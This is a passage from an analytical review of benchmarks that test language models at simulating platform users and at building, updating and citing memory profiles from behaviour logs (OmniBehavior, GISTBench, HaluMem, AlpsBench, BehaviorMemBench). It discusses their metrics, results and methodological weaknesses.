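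The models may have used only the simplest part of the history, though. Suppose one user likes 20 of 100 videos and another likes 2 of 100. A program that knows only these two rates ranks every video shown to the first user above every video shown to the second. Its AUC over both users is 0.73, higher than either model's. Given the wrong person's history, the program would have the wrong rates and lose this advantage. The three-way comparison therefore does not show whether a model learned what a person responds to or only how active the person is. A baseline that used only each user's past rates would help to distinguish these.

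### Evidence that is old and scattered

Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 180 purchases and similar events to see how far back the useful evidence lies. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the user's full log for the chain of earlier events that led to it, and labelled each earlier event as a root cause, a step that built up interest or a direct trigger. People then checked the chains. Over 60% of the decisions relied on cues more than three days old, and 81.8% of the chains spanned more than one scenario. In one chain, a user searched for the electronics brand Xiaomi, came across it in several parts of the app, including a live stream, over the next 12 days, and then made a purchase.

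These percentages are probably too high. A log with thousands of entries is likely to contain something related to almost any product, and the prompt told the model to look for events that led to the purchase. A human checker can confirm that the events are in the log and that the explanation is plausible, but not that the purchase depended on them. A useful control would be to run the same search for products that users viewed but did not buy, and count how often the model still finds a convincing chain of events.

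A user's interests also vary a lot from one day to the next. Chen and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard distance, the share of topics from two consecutive days that appear on only one of them. It averaged 0.63, compared with 0.17 for LoCoMo, a set of long conversations written largely by language models. The difference may come partly from comparing a video log with conversations, but it suggests that invented users are more consistent than real ones.

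Longer inputs did not consistently raise the scores, though they should help if the cues are often old. Chen and colleagues tested inputs from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens on the 66 users whose histories exceeded 128,000 tokens. The pattern tasks of LEAPS gave a similar result.

The detailed example in OmniBehavior concerns a user looking for accessories for a phone. With 48,000 tokens of history, the record included only a few brief glances at phone accessories. At 64,000, it also included a phone review that the user had watched to the end. At 96,000, it reached back to a search for the phone model, several comparison videos and 24 minutes in a related live stream. The full 128,000 tokens added a saved launch video, price checks and a question about which accessories would fit. Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted wrongly at the two shorter lengths and correctly at the two longer ones. Qwen3-235B was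 right at 96,000 and wrong again at 128,000, although the added entries supported the same correct prediction.

GPT-5.2 was right at every history length, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it can work from limited evidence. But the user did act in this case, so a model that tends to answer yes would also have been right every time. Telling these explanations apart would require similar cases in which the user lost interest.

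### Summaries and retrieval compared with the recent past

Chen and colleagues also tried two ways to bring in older entries, using Qwen3-235B as the reader. For retrieval, an embedding model found the 100 entries most relevant to the current situation. For summaries, Qwen3-32B condensed the history into at most 1,000 tokens each time 4,000 new tokens had built up. They compared both methods with the truncation used in the main runs, which keeps only the most recent entries that fit. The scores are F1 on the yes-or-no tasks.

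| | Videos | Live streams | Ads | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 18.26 | 23.84 | 23.19 | 19.22 | 21.13 |
| Retrieval | 17.90 | 24.44 | 23.03 | 16.14 | 20.38 |
| Summary | 20.70 | 31.06 | 24.86 | 20.45 | 24.27 |

In their main text, Chen and colleagues say both methods give modest gains, but in these detailed scores only the summary improved the average, by 3.1 points. More than half of that gain came from live streams. Retrieval scored 0.75 points below truncation, which is too small a difference to mean much. When Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-235B on the benchmark again for OmniSimulator, perhaps with a different prompt, it averaged 22.37 on the same four columns, 1.2 points above the first run. The summary's gain is larger than this difference between runs.

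The OmniBehavior paper attributes the weak results to retrieval looking for similar content and ignoring causes, and to summaries losing details. This may be right, but the experiment only compared scores. It did not test, for example, whether putting the retrieved entries back in chronological order or restoring details to a summary improved the predictions.

The summary also had the advantage of drawing on all three months, while truncation kept only the last 32,000 tokens. The result therefore shows that a summary of a long record can beat the recent part of it, but not that it can beat the full record, which would not have fitted in the input.

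It is harder to explain why retrieval did not help here. In the lunch example, a search for "noodles" returned only noodle orders, so it left out all the days without noodles. But a Kuaishou entry contains both an item and the user's reaction, so a search for similar videos should return ones the user skipped as well as ones they liked. Retrieval may not have helped because the 100 closest entries replaced the most recent ones, which give a better idea of the user's current mood and level of activity.

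### The "positive average person"

Chen and colleagues then compared the models' predictions with what the users had done. They found that models drift towards what they call a positive average person, who is more active, more polite and more like everyone else than real users are. An agent similarly falls back on an average when it recommends a popular restaurant without consulting its user's record.

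Real users took an action such as liking or buying on fewer than 10% of occasions. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated this rate by "40-60%". Chen and colleagues do not specify whether they mean a relative error or percentage points. If the true rate were 8%, a relative error would mean predicted rates of 11% to 13%, while an error in percentage points would mean 48% to 68%.

The published examples illustrate the error. Nine of the eleven models predicted that the man on the flour page would add the product to his cart, but he did not. Seven predicted that a young man would like a five-second beach party video, but he did not. In a third example, eight models correctly predicted that a woman would comment in a live stream. However, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3 Flash and four others answered yes in all three cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no in all three. These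 examples show how a model can be right about one person by giving the same answer for everyone, though three hand-picked cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Overpredicting activity matters most when the useful signal is a lack of interest. For example, a company might use simulated users to find out who is about to leave its app. If the simulated users keep liking and buying, the company will miss the warning signs.

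The models' messages to customer service were also too pleasant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each message as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1). Real customers' messages were often strongly negative, while the models' messages clustered around neutral and positive. The models relied on phrases such as "Could you" and "May I ask", while real users often wrote "refund", "fake", "broken" and "hurry up".

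One example in OmniBehavior does not fit this picture. A customer had complained that an electric comb had not arrived and had threatened to get the seller fined. Her real next message asked whether the comb had still not shipped since 22 September. Most of the models wrote something angrier, with threats to file a complaint or demands for compensation. A model may therefore continue and even exaggerate the hostility already in a conversation. None of the models' messages mentioned the date, the one detail that made the real message specific to this customer.

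### How similar the simulated users were

To measure whether the models kept people distinct, Chen and colleagues turned behaviour into a list of 19 rates, one for each of 19 actions, such as the share of items that a user liked, shared or downloaded. They then calculated two distances. The within-user distance shows how much one person's rates vary across that person's own history, and the between-user distance shows how much the rates differ from one person to another. The ratio is

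R = within-user distance / between-user distance

A ratio near 0 means people are consistent and easy to tell apart, while a ratio near 1 means two people differ no more than one person does from one period to another.

The following invented figures use only one action, the share of videos that a person likes, and split each record into two halves.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Real person A | 20% | 16% |
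| Real person B | 4% | 8% |
| Simulated person A | 32% | 28% |
| Simulated person B | 27% | 23% |

Every person in the table changes by 4 points between the halves, so the within-user distance is 4 in both groups. The between-user distance is the average difference between each half of A's record and each half of B's. For the real pair, the differences are 16, 12, 12 and 8, which average 12, so R is 4 / 12, or 0.33. For the simulated pair, they are 5, 9, 1 and 5, which average 5, so R is 4 / 5, or 0.8. The simulated people are also more active than the real ones.

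In OmniBehavior, the ratio was about 0.29 for real users and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones, and every model tested showed the same tendency. Two things about the measurement could exaggerate the gap. Chen and colleagues picked the 200 users from different groups, which makes them more distinct than randomly chosen users and lowers the ratio for real people. Rates calculated from few events are also noisy, and noise raises the within-user distance. The 6,000 tasks average only 30 per user, so the comparison is fair only if the real rates were calculated from equally few events. Noise seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, but calculating the ratio for simulated users from much larger samples would settle the question.

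### Where the bias could come from

Chen and colleagues suspect that the sameness comes from pre-training, when a model first learns general patterns from a very large amount of text. They attribute the politeness to the later training that makes models helpful and agreeable. Their experiments do not test either idea but do rule out some other explanations.

Missing information in the record can't be the whole cause of the error, because the human annotators did better with the same text. A missing instruction can't fully explain it either, because the prompt told the models to include "lack of interest, hesitation, or skipping" and not to respond positively every time, and they still predicted too much activity. However, the prompt did not mention how rare likes and purchases are, and Chen and colleagues did not compare different wordings, so a better prompt might still reduce the error.

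The main runs' temperature of 0.1 could explain part of the sameness, because at that setting a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. Suppose a model gives every video a 20% chance of being liked by one user and a 2% chance of being liked by another. Its most likely answer is "no" for every video and both users, so the two simulated users behave identically. Sampling answers in proportion to the model's probabilities would preserve the difference between them.

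A low temperature can also magnify a model's tendency to answer yes. A model that puts the chance of a like at 55% would answer yes about 88% of the time at this setting. But an accurate model would rarely put the chance that high, because real users act on fewer than one occasion in ten. The tendency must therefore have another source, most likely training.

For OmniSimulator, Chen and colleagues trained small models on the logs of 200 other Kuaishou users. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote 16 explanations for each of 13,389 recorded actions, following fixed steps: the user's profile, the user's recent state, how well the item fits, whether the decision looks reasoned or random, and a final decision. They kept only explanations that ended in what the user really did, which left 9,881 training examples. The results for Qwen3-8B on OmniBehavior were:

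| Version of Qwen3-8B | Overall score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 30.82 |
| No extra training, thinking mode on | 30.77 |
| Trained on the users' actions alone | 31.62 |
| Trained on free-form explanations | 34.34 |
| Trained on explanations with the fixed steps | 41.40 |

The last version scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 40.49 and predicted far fewer actions that did not happen. A small model can therefore get much more out of these logs than it does by default. Training on the actions alone barely helped, though it should have corrected much of the problem if the only fault were a wrong idea of how often people act. This evidence is not conclusive, because the filtering mostly removed difficult yes-or-no cases and so may have distorted the rates in the training data. The fixed steps also include a warning not to assume a positive mood, which mixes the effect of the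 instruction with that of the training. It is also unclear whether the method would work on another platform, or in a later period than the one it learned from.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports that models given only a prompt struggle to keep to the goals or profile of the user they are meant to simulate, which is one reason some groups train them. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2026) used 31,865 real online shopping sessions. Models given only a prompt matched 11.86% of the shoppers' actions, while a small model trained on real clicks and added explanations matched 17.26%.

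All the models in OmniBehavior had already been through the training that follows pre-training, so its results can't separate the effects of the two stages. *SimBench*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, allows that comparison because it tests models from before and after the later stage on 20 combined datasets of how groups of people answer questions and make decisions. Base models were better on average at reproducing groups whose answers were widely spread, and instruction-tuned models were better when most people gave similar answers. This fits the idea that training a model to be a good assistant narrows the range of people it can imitate. But SimBench measures groups, and a model could reproduce the spread of answers without being able to predict which person would give which answer. Running a base model and its instruction-tuned version on the same Kuaishou users would test the idea more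 directly.

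## Interests that the record does not support

A written profile of someone's interests is harder to check than OmniBehavior's predictions, which could be compared with what the user did next. If a model writes that someone "loves Italian cooking", the reader can't tell whether that is based on fifty videos or one. *GISTBench*, a benchmark from Meta (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), requires models to name the entries behind every interest and then counts those entries.

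### How an interest earns support

The model reads up to 100 entries at a time. Each entry describes a video in words and records what the user did with it. Likes, shares, comments and similar actions are explicit signs of interest. A long watch is an implicit sign, because the user may have left the video running. A skip counts against the interest. The model describes each interest in two to five words and lists the entries that support it.

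Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, acts as a judge and throws out cited entries that have nothing to do with the interest. The remaining entries must include one of the following:

- two explicit signs
- three long watches
- one explicit sign and two long watches

They may also include at most three skips. The prompt gives the models these rules, so no model fails for breaking a rule it was not given.

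The share of unsupported interests depends heavily on how the thresholds are set. When Fostiropoulos and colleagues moved each threshold by one step, GPT-OSS-120B's overall score ranged from 43.1% to 76.1%. The ranking of the models changed much less.

A bigger weakness is that the scoring considers only the entries a model cites. If a user watched three cooking videos to the end and skipped forty, a model can cite the three and its claim that the user is interested in cooking will count as supported. The false rule that GPT-OSS-120B accepted in LEAPS had the same weakness.

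### A profile of five interests

The first two interests below follow an example in GISTBench, and the other three are invented.

| Stated interest | Category | Explicit signs | Long watches | Skips | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA basketball highlights | Basketball | 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Italian cooking recipes | Recipes | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Lakers trade rumours | Basketball | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
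| Film photography | Photography | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Trail running | Running | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |

Three of the five interests have support, but GISTBench does not simply report 60%. It first sorts interests into 325 categories, so that a model can't raise its score by naming basketball in five different ways. For each category c, G(c) is the share of its interests that have support. Here G is 0.5 for basketball, 0 for recipes, and 1 for both photography and running, which adds up to 2.5. Then

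precision = ΣG(c) / number of categories in the profile = 2.5 / 4 = 0.63

recall = ΣG(c) / number of categories that could have been found = 2.5 / 8 = 0.31

Precision falls when a model states unsupported interests, and recall falls when it misses supported ones. Nobody knows the true number of categories to find, so Fostiropoulos and colleagues count every category in which at least one of the tested models had a supported interest for that user. The example assumes eight such categories. The combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.42 in the example.

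Now suppose the model writes "cooking" instead of "Italian cooking recipes". It can also cite a bread-baking video that the user watched, which makes three long watches and two skips, and the interest passes. Precision rises to 3.5 / 4, or 0.88. If recipes are among the eight categories, recall rises to 0.44 and F1 to 0.58. The user's record has not changed, and the profile is now less specific. A broader topic always has at least as many entries to cite, because every video about Italian cooking is also a video about cooking.

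Fostiropoulos and colleagues therefore score specificity as well. For each interest, they mix up to five of its cited videos with videos from other users to make a set of 50, then ask the judge to pick out the cited ones. In their basketball example, the judge found three of the four cited videos. An interest such as "entertainment" fits almost every video, so the judge would have to guess, and picking four of the 50 videos at random would find 8% of the cited ones on average. The final score covers only categories with a supported interest, so an invented interest gets no credit for being detailed.

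The test probably catches "entertainment" more reliably than "cooking". Before mixing the videos, the researchers remove other users' videos that relate to similar interests, so that the judge isn't penalised for choosing a cooking video that this user never saw. With those videos gone, even a vague label such as "cooking" may be enough to find the right three.

### What the eleven models scored

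The main test users are synthetic. Each one combines randomly chosen entries from a group of at least ten real people with shared interests, in shuffled order. This protects privacy, but it removes habits that depend on time or the order of events. The table shows median scores in percent for seven of the models.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1 | 60.5 | 67.8 | 74.0 |
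| GPT-5 | 67.8 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 43.9 | 56.5 | 79.0 |
| Claude 4.6 | 50.0 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.6 | 38.4 | 47.8 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 54.9 | 28.8 | 37.3 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.9 | 9.4 | 14.2 | 31.8 |

Precision was higher than recall for every model, and Fostiropoulos and colleagues conclude that the main problem is missed interests, not hallucinated ones. This conclusion calls for caution because precision and recall have the same numerator. Precision is therefore higher whenever a model names fewer categories than all eleven models together supported, which is likely for almost any single model. The gap between the two scores is weak evidence of how many interests are unsupported. Claude 4.6 named about as many categories as the whole group supported, and its precision was half the maximum.

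The list of findable categories is uncertain. In a check with seven of the models, 41.4% of the categories on the list were ones that only one model had found support for. Some of these may be real interests that the other models missed. Others may be coincidences, since a test user has several thousand entries and could easily have three long watches on one topic by chance.

The stronger models have similar specificity scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, matched the original on specificity but scored 19 points lower on F1. Models of this size can easily write a detailed label, so detail in a profile is poor evidence that the record supports the interest.

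Almost all the unsupported interests had too few positive entries, and between 1% and 23% had too many skips. Fostiropoulos and colleagues see this as a failure to count, which fits the tallying errors in Oolong. But the judge may account for part of the result. Four people who decided whether cited entries were relevant agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.52, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), and the study doesn't report how often the judge agreed with them.

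More entries per prompt seemed to help. When the researchers raised the number from 50 to 200, GPT-OSS-120B's precision rose from 74.4% to 88.9% and its recall from 86.0% to 96.8%, while the number of interests it named fell from 109 to 49. However, both recall figures are far above the model's 60.5% in the main test, which suggests a much shorter list of findable categories, so the model may not have found more of what each person liked.

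### Unsupported, untrue and out of date

An interest without support in the record can still be real. Fostiropoulos and colleagues also tested eight models on 593 real people who had reported their interests in a survey. For GPT-OSS-120B, 31.6% of the profile met the evidence rule, compared with 78.1% for synthetic users, who have far more entries. Yet 59.0% of the interests it listed matched what the people had reported. The model may have guessed well from little evidence, or the interests may have been broad enough to match many people's answers. Across the eight models, the survey scores and the benchmark's scores had a rank correlation of 0.67, so they ranked the models in broadly similar order.

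Some facts about a person are not in the log. *LogToPersona* (2026), a benchmark in which models describe a person from one day of phone activity, therefore treats the task as estimation and does not assume that every detail can be recovered.

An interest can also lose the support it once had. *StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with posts by more than 7,000 real users of five Chinese social platforms. A model updates its profile of the user after each batch of posts, then picks from a list the tags it predicts the user will use in the next batch. A quarter of the tags are correct. The wrong ones include the user's older tags, similar tags, trending tags and random tags.

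The 14 models rarely chose the similar, trending or random tags, with error rates almost always below 10%. But they chose between 48.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 71.9% (GPT-5-mini) of the older tags that the user did not use again. They were also much better at recognising continuing interests than new ones (82.3% against 23.2% for GPT-5-mini). The error rates for older tags are somewhat inflated, because a tag counts as dropped if it is missing from the next batch, and the data cover only 30 days. An interest that a user posts about every few weeks, such as hiking, could therefore be counted as dropped. The models also had to choose a fixed number of tags, so a model that could not recognise the new ones had to choose others instead.

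### Where a memory system goes wrong

GISTBench checks a finished profile, but an error can enter a memory system when the builder extracts facts, when it updates them, or when the reader answers a question. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scores these three stages separately. Language models wrote its test data, which consists of long conversations between 20 invented users and an assistant, 14,948 facts that a system should store, and 3,467 questions.

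They also planted false claims in the assistant's lines. In one example, the assistant mentions the user's friends Linda and Mark, the user replies with the names Linda and Joseph, and the memory system stores Mark. The table shows percentages for conversations of about 160,000 tokens per user. Zep, a fifth system, does not expose its stored memories by session, so its extraction scores are missing.

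| | MemOS | Mem0 | Supermemory | Memobase | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extraction:** facts found | 74.1 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 14.6 | – |
| Accuracy of stored memories | 59.6 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 32.3 | – |
| Planted claims ignored | 44.9 | 56.8 | 51.8 | 80.8 | – |
| **Updating:** changes made correctly | 62.1 | 25.5 | 16.4 | 5.2 | 47.3 |
| Changes missed | 37.5 | 74.0 | 82.5 | 94.3 | 52.3 |
| **Answering:** invented or wrong answers | 15.2 | 19.2 | 22.2 | 30.0 | 21.9 |
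| No answer because the memory was missing | 17.6 | 27.8 | 23.7 | 34.7 | 22.6 |

Most invented memories arose during extraction. Stored memories that matched one of the 14,948 facts were 86% to 92% accurate, while the published totals imply that the rest were only 4% to 14% accurate. MemOS stored 71,793 memories, almost five for every fact, so it found the most facts but also accepted more than half of the planted claims. Memobase ignored most of the planted claims but also missed most of the facts.

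The systems mostly missed updates. Wrong updates made up about 1% or less of the total, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A system that never stored a user's old job title has nothing to correct when the user changes jobs, so the change counts as missed. These errors carried over into the answers, and the systems got between a third and two thirds of the questions wrong.

The researchers also made a version with about a million tokens per user by adding unrelated questions about general knowledge and mathematics. On this version, Mem0 found 3.2% of the facts, while MemOS found 81.9% but ignored only 28.9% of the planted claims. MemOS gave the best answers in both versions, but several HaluMem researchers also developed MemOS, so an independent test of the ranking would be useful.

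### Real conversations and indirect information

Language models wrote the HaluMem conversations, and the users they invent tend to state things plainly. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 2,500 real conversations with chatbots. A model drafted the memories for each conversation, and human annotators checked them. Some memories record what a user states directly, such as their profession, and others have to be inferred.

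Every model found a larger share of the direct memories than of the indirect ones. The difference was small for DeepSeek-v3.2 (53.9% against 47.2%), but GPT-4.1-mini found 55.3% of the direct memories and only 0.3% of the indirect ones. It could copy what users said about themselves but inferred almost nothing that matched the annotators' list.

Xiao and colleagues then gave seven memory systems GPT-4.1-mini as their underlying model. All of them found more, but most of what they stored matched nothing on the list. EverMemOS found 93.4% of the memories, but only 5.0% of its entries matched. Mem0 had the best balance, with 69.2% recall and 44.6% precision. The unmatched entries aren't all hallucinations, as some may be true but trivial. The best models' F1 of 0.67 also looks better when compared with the 0.76 agreement between two human annotators.

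Real users also role-play. An office worker may pretend to be a student and later ask for help with a CV. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the assistant kept such fiction out of its answer. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 26.0% of cases by itself and in 14.4% to 22.4% with a memory system. A stored line such as "is a student" probably no longer shows that it came from a role-play.

Llama-4 Maverick did much better, at 73.4%, but it followed users' general preferences in only 18.2% of cases. A model that makes little use of the information it has about a person will seldom repeat something false about them. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, scored 75.2% on preferences and 30.0% on fiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.3% and 83.6% on the same two measures, so a model can do reasonably well at both.

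A profile therefore needs two scores for the same interests, one for how well the record supports them and one for how detailed they are. Measuring only unsupported claims would reward the generic outputs that made OmniBehavior's simulated users so alike. For example, a profile that says "enjoys videos and spending time with friends" would pass almost any evidence check but be useless. If only detail were measured, models could score well by inventing it, as the smaller DeepSeek model's scores suggest.

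### Profiles that cite their evidence

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, tried to improve both support and specificity. A small model first groups each day's searches and clicks into short notes about what the user was trying to do. A larger model then writes several personas per user, each with a label, descriptions and the reference numbers of the notes that support it. On data from a Korean online service, about 291 log entries became 84 notes and then five personas.

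The researchers trained the larger model by having it write several versions for each user, scoring them, and making high-scoring versions more likely. A version scored well if the notes behind a persona resembled each other, fitted its label, and directly supported the label and descriptions. The researchers call this last criterion truthfulness. GPT-5.1 then scored truthfulness from 0 to 1 on 300 new users per dataset.

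| | Korean online service | Mercari (second-hand shopping) | AOL web searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.725 | 0.612 | 0.607 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.769 | 0.624 | 0.635 |
| Gemma3-27B after training | 0.893 | 0.798 | 0.791 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 had the same instructions and also cited notes for every persona, but their claims still went beyond the evidence. The difference came from the training, and rewarding truthfulness accounted for only part of it. Without that reward, the score on the Korean data fell from 0.893 to 0.840, still above Claude's.

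The trained personas were also more specific. "Enthusiastic sports fan" became a spectator "mainly focused on tennis and baseball", from nearly the same notes. "Practical homemaker and household manager" became a household shopper who often uses Costco. Unlike "cooking" in the earlier example, the broad homemaker label isn't the safer claim, because it describes a role in life that seven notes about shopping and meals can't establish.

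More truthful personas also predicted behaviour better. When Choi and colleagues used their personas to rank about 44,000 documents, a document the user later opened appeared in the top 100 in 73.7% of cases, compared with 63.9% for GPT-5.1's personas. Removing the truthfulness reward lowered this only to 72.6%, while removing the reward for grouping similar notes lowered it to 68.8%. Better grouping may therefore explain more of the gain than greater truthfulness.

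Gemma3-12B wrote the notes used as evidence for each persona, and the judge compares the persona with those notes, not the original log. If a note describes a planned family holiday when the log contains only a search for flights, a persona called "family traveller" can cite the note correctly and still be wrong.

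## Shopping records over three years in BehaviorMemBench

A profile that accurately describes a person's past may still do little to predict what they do later. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested this with BehaviorMemBench, a benchmark made from the Taobao shopping logs mentioned earlier. A model reads a memory of one shopper's past and picks the product categories the shopper will turn to next. The memory may be a list of recent entries, a table of counts or a text that another model wrote.

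The logs run from February 2023 to June 2026. Wang and colleagues drew 2,000 users at random and kept the 1,194 who had at least 50 valid visits to products, so people who rarely shop on Taobao are missing. They merged consecutive events on the same product into one visit if no more than 30 minutes passed between them. They ignored refunds and cancelled favourites, so a returned coat still counts as a purchase. This left 913,271 visits.

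BehaviorMemBench then cuts each user's visits into batches. A batch ends at the first pause of more than 15 minutes after it has reached 50 visits or 120 days. The median user has 736 visits in 14 batches, and the median batch covers two weeks. The 1,194 users have 17,462 batches in total. Every batch except each user's last is followed by another, which gives 17,462 − 1,194 = 16,268 points at which a model can make a prediction.

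### Remembering and inferring

At each of these points, the memory covers only the batches so far, and the next batch supplies the right answers. A category is a right answer if the user bought a product in it, added one to the cart or favourites, or looked at one in detail. Quick clicks don't count. Taobao groups its product categories into broad domains, and the logs contain 2,119 categories in 161 domains.

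The remember test covers a user's established interests, while the infer test covers categories in domains the user has barely or never visited. The table gives the example of an invented shopper who buys a lot of sportswear, has looked at one tent and has never opened the car section.

| Category in the next batch | What the record contains | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | Earlier visits to running shoes | Remember |
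| Swimwear | No swimwear, but many other visits to sportswear | Remember |
| Camping stoves | No stoves, but one visit to outdoor gear | Infer (related) |
| Roof racks | No car products, but a fixed grouping links cars to outdoor gear | Infer (new) |
| Piano stools | Nothing in this domain or a linked one | Left out |

The swimwear case also requires some inference, so the remember test does not measure recall alone. Leaving out cases like the piano stools removes purchases that no memory could have predicted, but it also makes the infer test easier than predicting purchases in real life.

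For every right answer, the list contains three wrong ones. In the remember test, the wrong answers are categories that the user visited before but did not return to, unvisited categories from the same domains as the right answers, and random categories. In the infer test, the user has not visited any of the listed categories before. The reader knows how many right answers there are and must choose exactly that many, so picking at random finds a quarter of them on average, a score of 0.25.

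It is important to keep the two tests separate because a single list lets old interests crowd out new ones. StreamProfileBench, Wang and colleagues' benchmark of social media posts from earlier in 2026, used a single list. A simple rule that picked each user's most frequent past tags found 87.8% of the continuing interests but only 7.4% of the new ones. DeepSeek-v3.2 found 67.6% and 33.6%, respectively.

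The memory builder in BehaviorMemBench never receives the list of categories, because a shop can't foresee what it will later need to know about a customer. With the list, the builder could write notes about exactly those categories, and the test would no longer measure how well a general memory works. The same rule excludes retrieval, because a search needs a question. Memory systems that normally search their store must supply their recent entries instead, so the results do not show how such a system compares with plain retrieval in an assistant.

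### Memories that need no language model

Wang and colleagues compared eight memories, three of which a simple program can write. The one they call Long Context lists dated visits with product titles, categories, prices and actions. It keeps only the most recent entries that fit into 8,000 tokens, so "raw entries" is a better name for it. If an entry takes about 50 tokens, the memory holds about 160 visits, or roughly three of the median user's 14 batches.

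The frequency table lists a user's top 30 categories by a score that adds up points over all visits v to the category c:

score(c) = Σᵥ wᵥ × 0.9^kᵥ

Here k is the number of batches since the visit, and w is 1 for a click, 2 for detailed browsing, 3 for adding a product to the cart or favourites, and 5 for a purchase. A purchase five batches ago is worth 5 × 0.9⁵, or 2.95 points, about as much as adding a product to the cart in the latest batch. The template profile uses the same points to fill in a fixed form, which also lists categories that first appeared in the last three batches and categories absent for at least four.

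### Systems designed for conversations

Four of the other memories come from systems developed for conversations. In *Mem0* (2025), Chhikara, Khant and colleagues describe a system that works through a conversation one exchange at a time. A model reads the new messages, a summary of the conversation and the previous ten messages, and extracts facts such as "is vegetarian". For each fact, the system looks up the ten most similar facts in its store. The model then decides whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete one that the new fact contradicts, or change nothing.

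A-Mem (Xu, Mei and colleagues, *A-MEM*, 2025) keeps the original text of each interaction as a note, and a model adds keywords, tags and a short description. The system then finds the most similar existing notes, and the model selects which to link to the new one. The model may also rewrite the keywords, tags and descriptions of those older notes to reflect the new one.

Fang, Deng and colleagues (2025) designed *LightMem* to save tokens. A small model first deletes words that add little. The system then groups the remaining messages by topic, and a larger model summarises each group once enough text has built up. Later, when nobody is waiting for an answer, the system merges similar entries, allowing only newer entries to change older ones.

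Persona Tree, from *Inside Out* (2026) by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, is a fixed outline of a person's biological, psychological and social traits. A model fills it in by adding, updating or deleting short texts. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to make these edits.

None of the four systems ran quite as its makers intended in BehaviorMemBench. Wang and colleagues gave Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem each batch of visits as a single user message. They switched off LightMem's deletion and grouping steps, and ran Persona Tree with general Qwen models instead of its specially trained one. The reader received A-Mem's generated descriptions and keywords without the original notes. A low score is therefore some evidence of how these systems perform on click logs in this form, but little evidence of how they handle conversations.

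### How BehaviorMem gets from clicks to characteristics

Wang and colleagues' own system divides its memory along two axes, facts against inferences and long-term against short-term.

| | Long-term | Short-term |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that a program counts | Categories, brands and product attributes, with less weight for older visits | Products from the last three batches |
| Claims that a model infers | Lasting characteristics and interests | Current needs and one-off tasks |

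A model reaches a claim about a shopper by moving in a fixed order from behaviour to pattern, theme and characteristic. If a shopper looks at nappies, bottles and a cot within two weeks, the pattern is repeated visits to products for small babies, the theme is equipment for a newborn, and the characteristic is that the shopper is preparing to look after a baby. For demographic facts and social relations, the model then also copies a value from a fixed list, such as "has a child".

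Each step uses only the previous step's result as evidence. This stops the model from jumping from a single click to a statement about someone's life, but it also means that a later step can't correct an earlier one. If the shopper was buying presents for a friend's baby, every step could look reasonable and the claim would still be wrong. The system stores references to the visits behind each claim, so a person could check the claim against the log. This was not possible with the personas that cited only a model's notes.

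The rules for changing claims are cautious. Each claim has a confidence from 1 to 5. A new demographic or social value replaces a conflicting old one only if its confidence is higher, so a wrong value that once reached 5 stays, unless it clashes with another value. A model may revise an interest but may retire it only when new behaviour directly contradicts it. Short-term needs that stop appearing become dormant, so the system hides them from the reader but keeps them in case they return. These rules guard against damage from repeated rewriting, at the risk of keeping interests that the user has dropped.

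### Scores with the smaller reader

The table shows results when Qwen3-32B both wrote the memories and answered from them. Scores are the share of correct answers found, averaged first within each user and then across users.

| Memory | Remember | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw entries, most recent 8,000 tokens | 0.647 | 0.426 |
| Frequency table | 0.644 | 0.424 |
| Template profile | 0.593 | 0.417 |
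| BehaviorMem | 0.612 | 0.443 |
| LightMem | 0.604 | 0.422 |
| A-Mem | 0.535 | 0.442 |
| Persona Tree | 0.497 | 0.414 |
| Mem0 | 0.438 | 0.408 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two memory systems that scored highest on the remember test did not use a language model to write the memory. BehaviorMem came third, ahead of the other systems that did. Mem0 did worst by a wide margin. It extracts facts that people state about themselves, and a list of product visits contains very few of those.

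With the frequency table, the reader wrongly chose 26.7% of the categories that the user had visited before but did not return to, compared with 21.3% with raw entries and 22.3% with BehaviorMem. A category can stay in the table's top 30 long after a burst of shopping, such as the months after moving house, even though the user has everything they need.

In the infer test, all eight memories scored within 3.5 points of each other. A-Mem was 0.001 behind BehaviorMem, a gap too small to be meaningful, since BehaviorMem's own scores for related categories differ by 0.002 between two of the published tables. The choice of model that writes the memories matters as much as the choice of method. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote them instead, A-Mem fell from 0.442 to 0.424, while BehaviorMem stayed at 0.442. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

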